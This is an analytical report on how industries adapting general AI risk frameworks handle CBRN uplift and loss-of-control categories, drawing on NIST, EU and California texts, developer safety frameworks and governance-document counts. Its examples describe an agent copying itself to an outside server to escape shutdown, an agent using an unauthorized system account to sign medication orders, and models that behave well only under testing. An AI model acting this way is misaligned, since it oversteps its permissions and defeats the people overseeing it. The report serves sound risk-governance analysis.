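# What happens to catastrophic-risk categories when industries adapt general AI risk frameworks

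## The general frameworks and the catastrophic risks they name

A general AI risk framework is a document that helps organizations in any industry find, measure and reduce the dangers of the AI systems they build or use. Most of the risks it lists are everyday failures, such as false answers, leaked personal data or biased decisions. A few are catastrophic-risk categories, which are types of danger that could kill or injure many people or do damage on a comparable scale. The two central categories are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and loss of human control over AI.

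Banks, hospitals, utilities and their regulators adapt general AI risk frameworks to their own work. These sector adaptations have good reason to differ from their sources, since a lender and a grid operator face different hazards. But an adaptation can also weaken or drop a catastrophic-risk category for no good reason. To tell whether this has happened, a reader has to know what the category originally meant, and the general frameworks define these categories differently.

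### CBRN uplift

CBRN uplift is the added ability an AI system gives someone to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For example, a person with no scientific training might want to produce a toxin, but the relevant facts are scattered across published papers they cannot follow. A chatbot that gathers the facts, explains them and corrects the person's mistakes has provided uplift, even if every fact was already public. Uplift is the difference between what the person can do with the model and what they could do with a search engine and a library.

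That comparison underlies the discussion of CBRN weapons in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what web searches gave. It also noted that making a chemical or biological agent still requires expertise, materials and infrastructure, and that specialized biological design tools might add abilities that text models lack.

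Those findings describe the models of 2024 and are a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026. Methods for measuring uplift are also unsettled. On November 24, 2026 the agency opened a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with a deadline of February 22. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the term US federal agencies now use for AI.)

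### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a company might give an AI agent, a system that acts on its own through software tools, a backlog of invoices to clear, and the agent might copy itself to an outside server. If staff then shut down the original because it was paying the wrong suppliers, the copy would keep running, and nobody at the company would be able to find it.

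Experts use "loss of control" for much more than this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes concerns ranging from present-day risks to existential ones, including fast scenarios, in which an AI system copies itself out of its developer's computers, and slow ones, in which people gradually lose their influence over events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that several laws and bills already address the danger, but Apollo Research, the AI safety organization that produced the playbook, says policymakers lack a shared understanding of what the phrase concretely means. Experts also disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk, according to the House of Lords Library, which does research for the upper house of the British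 parliament.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the US, defines a narrower category that is easier to observe, the "SI control incident". In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker induced, for example by hiding commands in text the agent reads. Their examples include unauthorized financial transactions and unauthorized use of physical actuators, the parts that move machinery.

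An agent that makes one forbidden transfer and then obeys a shutdown command has caused a control incident, though its operators still have control in the stronger sense. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which originate with an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system. One event can be both, but a plan written only to keep intruders out would miss an agent that misuses access its operator gave it. This matters for industries that might assign every AI danger to their large existing cybersecurity programs.

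### Where the frameworks name them

The main general framework in the United States is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide to managing the risks AI poses to individuals, organizations and society. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences, so a very unlikely event can still rank high if it would kill enough people. NIST also publishes "profiles", which are versions of the framework tailored to a technology, use or sector. Its 2024 profile for generative AI added a list of specific dangers.

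The profile contains twelve risks. CBRN information or capabilities comes first. The others are:

- confabulation, meaning false content that a model states with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes people's over-reliance on AI
- information integrity, which includes disinformation campaigns
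- information security, which includes AI-assisted hacking
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, which concerns opaque third-party parts and poor vetting of suppliers

Loss of control is not one of the twelve risks. NIST said it covered risks for which evidence existed at the time of writing and did not consider speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That rule probably explains the omission, although NIST did not specifically say so. The rule was defensible in July 2024, but the October 2026 federal guidance on control incidents shows how much has changed since. NIST had allowed for such changes by stating that future updates might add risks.

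No such update to the profile has appeared. On its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, NIST still offers the July 2024 version and says it is revising the 2023 framework itself. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework, as NIST notes beside the framework's online text. None of those subjects bears directly on CBRN uplift or loss of control. If NIST made the same edits to the profile, they could affect its entries on information integrity, bias and environmental impacts.

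The European Union's list is shorter and covers more severe risks. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, providers of these models must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. In the Code, loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and the model's resistance to having its goals changed.

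California's Senate Bill 53, a state law of September 2025 on the developers of the largest models, attaches numbers. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two results. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

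- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The legislature excluded information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than another such model. This exclusion resembles the comparison that defines uplift, but it is cruder. It might or might not cover the toxin-maker's chatbot, which only assembles and explains public facts, depending on whether a court considers the assembled explanation "substantially similar" to the scattered papers. The single-incident condition more clearly excludes most of the slow scenarios that Barrett and colleagues include under loss of control.

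| Danger | NIST profile, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | California SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Easier access to harmful information or design capabilities, for weapons or other dangerous agents | Enabling attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |
| Loss of control | Not among the twelve risks | Named | Model evades its developer or user |
| Cyberattack | Part of information security | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Attack without meaningful human oversight |
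| Manipulation | Overlaps with information integrity | Named | Not in the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Numerical threshold for harm | None in the list of risks | None in the list of risks | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |

Even the category that all three texts share is defined differently in each. If a laboratory used an AI tool to modify a pathogen and the pathogen escaped by accident, the event would fit the European wording. It would fit the Californian wording much less well, since that clause concerns weapons. A hospital network or drug company could therefore narrow the category considerably just by choosing which text to adapt.

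### The developers' own frameworks

AI companies write frameworks too. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of them committed to publishing policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies published by then against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers describe the criteria as aspirational, so a low score partly reflects how young the field is. The companies also differ in which dangers they cover, and those differences do not depend on the scoring scale.

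Nine of the twelve companies monitor at least two of four risk domains: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Only Google DeepMind covers all four. Stelling and colleagues count it as covering loss of control because it monitors automated machine-learning research, which they treat as one form of that risk. OpenAI divides loss-of-control risk more finely, into long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards.

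Most companies give little or no reason for leaving a category out. Meta and OpenAI say that a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible to be included, but neither explains why the categories it excludes fail these criteria. Cohere gives an argument that critics can dispute. It excludes radiological and nuclear risks, along with autonomy and self-replication, because it says studies of them are immature and often lack a clear account of how harm would occur.

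Loss of control scores lowest even where companies name it. The median score for measures against it was 6%, the lowest in the risk-treatment part of the evaluation. xAI, for instance, sets a numerical limit for misuse but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as exploratory, and gives no criteria for deciding when the risk is acceptable.

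The companies do not agree on what scale of harm is catastrophic, either. xAI sets the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. California's threshold is 50 people. An industry body that wanted to copy an existing definition of catastrophe would have to choose among figures that differ by a factor of 20 or more.

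Stelling and colleagues also found that no company commits to a process for discovering new domains of risk. A danger missing from the initial list will therefore probably stay missing. Their scores reflect the policies at the time of the assessment, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, which employed them, had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework.

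### From general framework to company policy

A risk category can pass through five kinds of document before it affects anyone's daily work: the general framework, a profile, a sector adaptation, a control catalogue and the company's own policy. A control catalogue is a master list of controls that firms use to comply with many frameworks at once. The order is not strict, and a company may skip steps or go straight back to the general framework.

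NIST designed the second step to allow changes. It defines a profile as an implementation of the framework for a particular setting, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. An organization that gives less attention to CBRN weapons because its AI system only sorts invoices is using the framework as NIST intended. A similar reduction is harder to judge when the organization doesn't explain it or when the system has much broader capabilities.

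Sector adaptations are still appearing. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, according to its framework page. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in ordinary business such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Some parts of the framework extend model risk management, banks' established practice of validating and monitoring the models they use to make decisions.

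Later in the process, compilers of catalogues break each risk into control objectives, which are statements of what an organization must achieve that auditors can use to check it. They often rely on crosswalks, tables that match the items of one framework to those of another. The AI governance framework from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, contains a link of this kind. Its reference page *NIST AI 600-1* points users to the federal profile and its twelve categories, "from CBRN information to value chain integrity".

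Losses can accumulate along this route. A compliance officer who works from a control catalogue may never read the general framework, and so would not notice if the sector adaptation in between had dropped an entry. A crosswalk can also hide a loss, because a match between two headings shows only that someone judged them related. For example, a crosswalk might match "CBRN information or capabilities" with "harmful content", even though a filter for abusive language does not measure CBRN uplift.

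### Six things that can happen to a category

At each step a category meets one of six outcomes.

- Kept: the category passes into the new document with its meaning intact. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote an example company policy based mainly on a draft of the EU Code, and it retains all four of the Code's risks.
- Redefined: the name stays and the meaning changes. A hospital might use "loss of control" for doctors who rely too heavily on an AI diagnosis.
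- Merged: the category disappears into a broader one. In a footnote, NIST suggests one way of grouping its twelve risks that places CBRN under "misuse by humans", beside privacy, hacking and abusive imagery.
- Made conditional: the category applies only in stated circumstances. A chemicals company might test for CBRN uplift only when an AI tool can propose new molecules.
- Reassigned: the document names another party to handle the danger. A bank's policy might require the developer of its chatbot to test for CBRN uplift and send the bank the results.
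- Dropped: the category is gone and nobody takes it over. Cohere's rejection of radiological and nuclear risks is an example, with the reason attached.

Merging a risk category into a broader one and making it conditional both dilute it. If weapons risks are merged into "misuse", a firm can satisfy an auditor with controls against phishing and fake images without ever checking whether its model helps anyone build a weapon. A conditional category depends on someone checking whether the condition holds. The chemicals company's rule is close to worthless unless someone examines each new tool for the ability to design molecules.

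Redefining a risk can be harmless or even useful, as when a regulator replaces a vague phrase with something an inspector can observe. It becomes misapplication when the new definition no longer covers the original danger. Doctors' over-reliance on AI is a real problem, and the profile covers it under human-AI configuration. But if a hospital defines "loss of control" as over-reliance and trains its doctors to question AI diagnoses, it would record the risk as addressed without having done anything about an agent that evades shutdown.

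A document reassigns a risk category only if it names someone else to handle it. A bank that leaves out CBRN uplift because it assumes the developer, the company that builds the AI model, will handle it has dropped the category, even if the assumption is reasonable. The bank could reassign it by naming the developer and specifying the test. In such cases, the developer may be the only protection for the deployer, the company that uses the model in a product or in its own work. So the unevenness that Stelling and colleagues found matters to banks and hospitals too. A deployer that passed nuclear and radiological risks to Cohere would have been relying on a company that, in the policy they scored, had declined to cover them.

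### Why a missing word does not prove a missing safeguard

Counting how often a phrase occurs is the quickest way to compare documents, but it easily misleads because documents can describe the same risk in different words. In the AGORA text of SB 53, the definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The phrase "loss of control" appears elsewhere in the law but not in that definition. The federal definition of a control incident by NIST, NSA and CISA doesn't use the phrase either, and a search for "AI" would also miss it because the agencies write "SI".

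Sector documents also use their own terms. The OCC has headings on human-in-the-loop controls, third-party and vendor risk, and operational resilience. Measures under headings like these could preserve people's ability to stop an AI system without mentioning "loss of control", or they could fall well short of that. A document may also include a category by citing another document that contains it. Labeling a category "dropped" therefore requires reading the whole text and searching for synonyms.

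Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may also do more internally than it publishes, or less than it promises. They point to xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's properties and test results.

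## Why an industry might change or drop a category

xAI's missing model card is a small case of something sociologists have studied since the 1970s, the gap between an organization's stated policies and what its staff do. Research on that gap, and on how rules change as organizations adopt them, helps explain what an industry might do to a catastrophic-risk category. The researchers were writing about schools, hospitals, town councils and employers, so applying their work to AI takes some inference.

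### Policies that stay separate from the work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organizations acquire many offices and procedures because outsiders expect them, even when they do little for daily work. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a responsible organization should have, such as a safety department or a formal hiring procedure. An organization without these looks negligent to courts, insurers and investors, so it adopts them whether or not they work.

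Staff have trouble applying general rules to particular work, so close inspection would mostly document inconsistency. Organizations therefore separate their formal structure from what they actually do, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate the work to professionals and keep the goals vague, and data on results are no longer visible. In their example, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this by accepting credentials at face value instead of inspecting the work.

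Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. They thought people who believe in an organization may do good work informally behind its official structure, and they took no position on whether such organizations serve society worse overall. They made a theoretical argument with illustrations and left the testing to later research.

Decoupling, the gap between a company's formal policies and its actual practices, should be strongest where nobody can easily judge the product. Catastrophic risks are an extreme case, because success means a very rare event did not happen. In most years a hospital with no precautions will have the same record as a hospital with excellent ones. The theory therefore predicts that a catastrophic-risk category will survive in name wherever regulators, insurers or customers expect to see it, often with no test, budget or responsible person attached. Companies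 in the same industry should have similar lists of risks but very different practices. Where no outsider looks for the category, a company gains no legitimacy by including it and may well leave it out.

### How ideas change as they travel

Barbara Czarniawska and Kerstin Sahlin, who study organizations in Sweden, looked at what happens to an idea's content when one organization takes it from another. *Translating Organizational Change* (Czarniawska and Sevón, 1996) collects early work from this school of research.

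*Barbara Czarniawska* (Corvellec and Eriksson-Zetterquist, 2017) describes Czarniawska's account of how ideas spread. Somebody turns an idea into an object that can travel, such as a slide presentation or a pamphlet. People elsewhere pick it up, interpret it through their own traditions, needs and means, and turn their interpretation into local action, perhaps a budget line, a task force and an instruction manual. If staff repeat those actions until they take them for granted, the idea has become part of the institution. The idea changes along the way, and it catches on only if it fits categories people already have.

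An industry will probably keep an AI risk category if one of its compliance functions already handles something similar. Banks have fraud teams that look for unauthorized payments, so those teams could also handle unauthorized payments made by AI agents. Banks have no similar team for AI that helps someone make a nerve agent, except perhaps the staff who check customers against sanctions lists. A drug company with a biosafety office might find CBRN uplift more familiar than unauthorized payments. However, the office that takes on a category will tend to redefine it as the work that office already does.

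Sahlin and her colleague Linda Wedlin grouped these changes into three kinds of editing rule, which Carlsson (2021) summarizes in *Exploring the many tales behind success*. Editors remove details tied to the original time and place and connect the idea to familiar practices. They recast it as a problem with a cause and a solution, often in line with a law or a current debate. They also give it an appealing label or story. An electricity company's drafter who applied all three to loss of control might cut the scenario of a model copying itself, as a concern for AI laboratories. The drafter might then recast the rest as operator error that training can fix and title the section "human oversight". Each edit is defensible, but the resulting section would not cover an agent that evades shutdown.

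Carlsson studied a management model that gave Swedish schools and other public units more autonomy. In 35 interviews across two municipalities, Carlsson found that politicians, officials and school staff had each edited the model differently to suit their own needs. If hospitals behave the same way, the security office, the clinicians and the lawyers could each define the same AI danger differently, and staff might not follow the version in the published policy.

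The Norwegian scholar Kjell Arne Røvik holds that people who translate an idea into a new setting can copy it, add to it, omit parts of it or alter it, and that each choice is reasonable under some conditions. Choosing well takes knowledge of the idea, of local practice and of the rules of translation themselves. *Implementing New Practice* (2021) assessed this theory in a Norwegian health trust, where a working group, mainly doctors and administrators, had to work out what a new way of planning doctors' schedules would involve. Skill in running projects was a key influence on how the group translated the plan. This is only one case, and it concerned scheduling, but if groups that adapt AI frameworks work similarly, they may omit a category that nobody can turn into a finished item by the deadline, however serious the risk.

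### When firms decide what compliance means

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied rules that have the force of law. The US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. Employers had to work out what counted as discrimination and how to measure compliance, according to the account of her 1992 article in *Organizations and Law*, a guide to her work from Talking About Organizations.

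Edelman (2016) developed the argument in *Working Law*. Compliance professionals interpret an ambiguous law for employers and recommend visible structures, such as antidiscrimination policies and complaint procedures. These structures spread from firm to firm, and managers reshape the law's ideals to suit the business. Eventually judges accept the structures as evidence of compliance, even where discrimination continues, so the firms help set the standard that courts apply to them.

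A rule that required "appropriate measures against serious AI risks" would likewise take its practical meaning from the first checklists to spread through the industry. A category missing from those checklists would be hard to restore, because a regulator looking for the normal standard of care would find that every respectable firm omits it. Precise wording, such as California's casualty threshold, is harder to reinterpret, although lawyers could still argue about when a model has "materially contributed" to the deaths.

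### What a risk register counts

An organization ranks its dangers in a risk register, where each entry typically needs an owner, scores for likelihood and impact, and a control. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organizations under pressure to answer for failures become preoccupied with "secondary" risks, meaning risks to their own reputation. A register makes this easy because staff usually score impact by its effect on the organization's objectives, so harm to people outside the organization counts only to the extent that it leads to lawsuits, fines or bad press.

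A bank that counts only its own losses can rank a catastrophic risk far below a routine one. Suppose, using invented figures, that its chatbot has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that does $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but if the bank can lose at most $2 billion before it fails, its own expected loss is only $20,000. A privacy breach with a 5% yearly chance and a $10 million cost to the bank has an expected cost of $500,000. The attack is the bigger risk when everyone's losses are counted, but on the bank's register it is 25 times smaller than the breach.

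Many registers use a cruder calculation, multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score, each from 1 to 5. The attack then gets 5 (1 for likelihood times 5 for impact), while a nuisance that scores 3 on both gets 9. Power's argument therefore implies that company registers will list CBRN uplift as a legal or reputational risk, if they list it at all, and will record loss of control as business interruption.

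### The case for leaving categories out

One good reason for an industry to omit a category is that its firms can't test for it. To measure CBRN uplift, a bank would need scientists who understand how people make weapons, volunteers to attempt tasks with and without the model, and a secure place to keep the results. Banks have none of these. The developer can run the test once for all its customers, and can act on the result by retraining the model or blocking certain answers. If a thousand banks ran their own tests, they would mostly repeat one another's work, and each would create another file of dangerous questions and answers that someone could steal. The EU Code and California's SB 53 both place their duties on developers, which fits this reasoning.

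The bank also adds little to the danger. If the developer sells the same chatbot to the public, an attacker can use it without working at a bank.

An industry might also drop a category to free up attention for other risks. A risk committee that spends an hour on nerve agents has an hour less for far more likely harms, such as leaked data or loan decisions that wrongly reject applicants. Meyer and Rowan's theory also suggests that if staff cannot act on a category, its entry will probably become ceremonial. A ticked box can be worse than a blank one, because an auditor who sees the tick will assume that someone is dealing with the danger.

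### The case against

Developers test models, but deployers build the systems in which people use them. A deployer decides who gets an account, which databases and tools the model can access, and what it may do without approval. Sometimes the deployer also persuades the developer to relax a filter. Because of these choices, earlier test results may not apply to the deployed system.

The firm's own judgment of which risks are relevant is also suspect here. A bank has good reason to judge credit risk carefully because its own money is at stake. But its risk register undercounts mass harm to outsiders, perhaps by a factor of 50, as in the invented example. A firm's conclusion that such harm is someone else's responsibility deserves more scrutiny when it also saves the firm money.

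The handover can fail. A bank may assume that the developer tests for weapons knowledge, while the developer assumes that its business customers vet their users. Both assumptions are reasonable, but both can be wrong, and then nobody does either job. A bank that files the developer's safety report without reading it is like the outsiders Meyer and Rowan described, who accept a credential in place of an inspection.

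How much attention an added category takes depends on what its entry requires. Adding loss of control to NIST's twelve risks makes thirteen. An entry that names the developer, the required test and the employee who reads the result might take a few hours a year, which is worth spending even on an unlikely catastrophe. The objection to long checklists is a reason not to make every bank run a weapons test, but a much weaker reason not to ask every bank to know who runs one.

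### A hospital buys a chatbot

A hospital might buy a general chatbot for its staff, who at first use it to draft letters and summarize guidelines. A year later, the IT department might connect it to patient records and let it work as an agent that books appointments, sends messages and prepares medication orders for a pharmacist to approve.

The hospital has a strong case for omitting CBRN uplift. It employs no weapons specialists, and the model can provide the same information about toxins there as anywhere else. Its safety staff have wrong doses and leaked records to worry about. The sensible arrangement is a contract that requires the developer to test each major version for uplift, send the hospital the results and report any failure of the model's safeguards. Of the six outcomes, this counts as reassignment, because the developer takes on the category.

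The hospital still has some duties here. Emergency doctors treat poisonings, so a chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents will frustrate them. If the hospital asks for a medical version with looser filters, the developer's test of the ordinary version won't cover it. Shared logins on ward computers could also give visitors and contractors access to that version. The hospital therefore has to ask for a new test when the filters change and control who can use the accounts, neither of which requires knowledge of weapons.

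Loss of control is different because the hospital may be better placed than the developer to stop it. Suppose the agent has a backlog of discharges to clear, and thirty of them are waiting for a pharmacist's signature. It finds a system account with approval rights and signs the orders itself. The developer may have tested the model for a tendency to get around restrictions, but it doesn't know this account exists. The hospital created the account, can see the log and can revoke the access. The developer might be able to cut off the whole service, but that would also stop every legitimate use, possibly during a night shift.

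The hospital could also lose control more slowly. If staff stop practicing the manual procedures, managers may be unable to switch the agent off without closing wards. This could happen even if the model does not resist shutdown.

The loss-of-control category has to be split between the developer and the hospital. A hospital can do nothing about a model that copies itself out of the developer's computers, and it is badly placed to discover that a model behaves well only when tested. The developer is therefore responsible for its own security and the model's tendencies, while the hospital is responsible for permissions, monitoring and being able to carry on without the agent.

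CBRN uplift depends mostly on what the model knows, which is nearly the same for every customer, so it suits a single central test. Loss of control depends heavily on what each customer lets the model do. A hospital policy stating that "frontier risks are a matter for the developer" would therefore be roughly right about CBRN uplift, but it would wrongly leave loss of control to a company that cannot see the hospital's systems. There are exceptions. A laboratory that connects a model to equipment for making DNA has its own duty to address CBRN risk, and a hospital whose chatbot only drafts letters faces little risk of losing control.

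### Telling tailoring from neglect

A hospital already has IT access controls and procedures for working when computers fail, but no weapons office. Czarniawska's account therefore predicts that the hospital will keep something like loss of control and drop CBRN uplift. A careful hospital that followed the division-of-labor argument would produce nearly the same document. Readers of sector documents therefore cannot tell from the kept and missing categories alone whether anyone thought about them, and need other evidence.

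| Evidence | Suggests sensible tailoring | Suggests neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | Refers to what this system can do and reach | Identical for every system, or absent |
| Party that takes over | Named, and has accepted the duty in writing | "The vendor", or nobody |
| Records of work | Test results, revoked permissions, shutdown drills | Policy text and attendance lists |
| Impact scores | Include harm to people outside the organization | Include only money, reputation and service |
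| Drafters | Knew both the danger and the industry's work | Knew only one of them |
| New tools or permissions | Staff reconsider the category | The category stays out |

A written reason is weak evidence because it is easy to produce, and Meyer and Rowan point out that formal analyses help managers show after a failure that their procedures were prudent. A missing reason also proves little, since busy drafters leave out many things they have considered. Evidence that takes effort to produce is more convincing. For CBRN uplift, that would be a developer's test report on the version the hospital runs, along with a record of what the hospital did about the findings. For loss of control, it would be a planned drill in which staff switch the agent off and keep the wards running without it.

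## Counts across government documents and company filings

Test reports and shutdown drills are evidence about one organization, so to find patterns across industries, researchers need texts they can collect by the hundred, such as laws, agency guidance and annual reports. Several teams have counted how often these texts mention particular AI dangers. None compared a general framework with a sector's rewrite of it, so their counts can't prove that an industry dropped a category, but they do show where drafters treat catastrophic risks in detail and where they barely mention them.

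### How often US federal documents name the dangers

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents from AGORA, the archive of AI laws and policies. Each document's last major activity, such as its proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative had used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score the documents on 24 types of risk and 14 sectors of the economy. A score of 1 meant no mention, and a 2 meant a mention of a few sentences at most, without specific measures. A score of 3, "good coverage", usually required at least a paragraph that set out clear measures against the risk.

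Hung and colleagues derived two figures from these scores. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those documents that give it good coverage. For instance, 123 documents mention dangerous AI capabilities, a breadth of 18%, and 40 of the 123 give them good coverage, a depth of 33%.

The 24 types come from a taxonomy that the initiative built from 74 existing frameworks and publishes on its page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Neither CBRN uplift nor loss of control has its own entry. One entry covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons together, and "dangerous capabilities" also includes a model's ability to help develop weapons. Parts of loss of control appear in at least four entries.

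| Type of risk | Relevant part of CBRN uplift or loss of control | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Weapons development, deception, self-proliferation | 123 | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | People using AI to develop CBRN weapons | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | People gradually handing key decisions to AI | 64 | 16 | 25% |
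| AI pursuing its own goals | Systems acting against their designers or users | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Multi-agent risks | Collusion or cascading failures among AI systems | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Security vulnerabilities of AI systems (for comparison) | Attackers manipulating a system | 332 | 73 | 22% |

The breadth figures look low partly because many of these documents had no reason to discuss catastrophe. One is a section on hydrology research fellowships in a flood-forecasting bill, and another would set up AI training for government procurement staff. Hung and colleagues gave every document equal weight, so each of these counts as much as a major executive order.

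Depth is more informative because it is measured only across documents that mention the risk. Of the 38 documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals, 28 contain no detailed measures against it. But shallow treatment is common for everyday risks too. No risk reached a depth of 50%, and security vulnerabilities, the most widely mentioned risk, reached only 22%. The entry that includes weapons had the third-highest depth of the 24. Federal drafters therefore seem to treat weapons and cyberattacks fairly thoroughly once they mention them, and the parts of loss of control less so. The multi-agent figure is based on only nine documents, which is too few to interpret, since one more with good coverage would have doubled it.

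A smaller count that includes European law also found little detail. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, policies and other governance instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average was 0.64. Only 2% of the scores, or about 12 of 609, were 3s, and almost all of them were for two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. A 3 meant that the drafters had tried to write enforceable provisions, whether or not the provisions were any good.

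### How reliable the federal counts are

The weapons figure has a problem because the appendix by Hung and colleagues swaps the definitions of two categories, "cyberattacks and weapons" and "fraud". A change of numbering probably caused the mix-up. An earlier version of the taxonomy, listed by MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, has cyberattacks and weapons as entry 4.2 and fraud as entry 4.3. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since swapped the two numbers, and its current page gives each category the right definition. Hung and colleagues use the new numbers with the definitions in the old order.

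If the mistake affects only the printed appendix, 112 documents mention cyberattacks or weapons and 48 cover them well. But if the language model used the mismatched definitions, it may have classified weapons documents as fraud. The correct figures would then be 160 and 62, which the paper reports for fraud. So between 16% and 23% of the documents mention cyberattacks or weapons. The share of these that cover them well is 43% in the first case and 39% in the second, both higher than for any loss-of-control entry.

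Even the right count would be a poor measure of how many documents address CBRN uplift. A bill about AI-written malware fits the definition and could score 3 without mentioning pathogens or nuclear material. The number of documents with detailed measures against CBRN uplift could therefore be far below 48.

The scoring tends to err upward. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that language models overstated the coverage in documents that contained governance-related language. On an older page, its *AI Governance Map*, the initiative said the count for "governance failure" was unreliable because the model understood the concept poorly. Hung and colleagues report 267 mentions of governance failure, the second-highest figure in their study, although their rubric calls for an explicit description of how governance might fail. An upward bias makes the low counts for loss of control more believable,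 since the true counts may be even lower. However, the model may have missed documents that describe loss of control in unfamiliar words.

Checks against human readers have been limited. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the project's pilot, compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative was still working on a systematic validation when it published results from a March 2026 snapshot of the archive.

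The counts depend on the choice of documents as much as on the scoring. AGORA holds texts that deal directly with AI and typically leaves out general laws that also apply to it. For example, a bank examiner can use general rules on safety and soundness against a badly run AI system, but those rules would add nothing to finance's count. The study also doesn't cover private standards or state law. The Treasury-backed framework for financial firms is missing because it came out after the corpus closed.

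The 684 documents also include both proposals and enacted texts. In April 2026, CSET announced an update to the wider mapping project, covering more than 1,000 documents. According to a Substack summary of that update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 44% of the documents classed as binding law are in force, 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals. A detailed paragraph on dangerous capabilities may therefore come from a defunct bill.

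### Finance, health care and the divergence score

Hung and colleagues also asked whether the sectors most exposed to AI risks receive the most federal attention. For exposure, they relied on *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts in 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own. Their ratings included how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

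Finance and insurance received a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 of the 684 federal documents mention the sector, and 36 of those describe in any detail how AI should be governed there. The counts are 170 and 67 for health care and social assistance, and 415 and 282 for national security. When Hung and colleagues combined breadth and depth, finance and health care had the widest gaps between vulnerability and coverage of all 14 sectors.

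They measured each gap with a divergence score. Finance and fraud show how it works:

1. Rescale the experts' rating to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. Finance's rating of 5 for fraud becomes (5 − 1) / 4 = 1.
2. Find the sector's share, meaning the fraction of documents on the risk that also mention the sector. For finance and fraud it is 20%, or 0.2.
3. Subtract the share from the rescaled rating. The divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

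Hung and colleagues combine a sector's 24 divergences into one score by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring gives large divergences extra weight.

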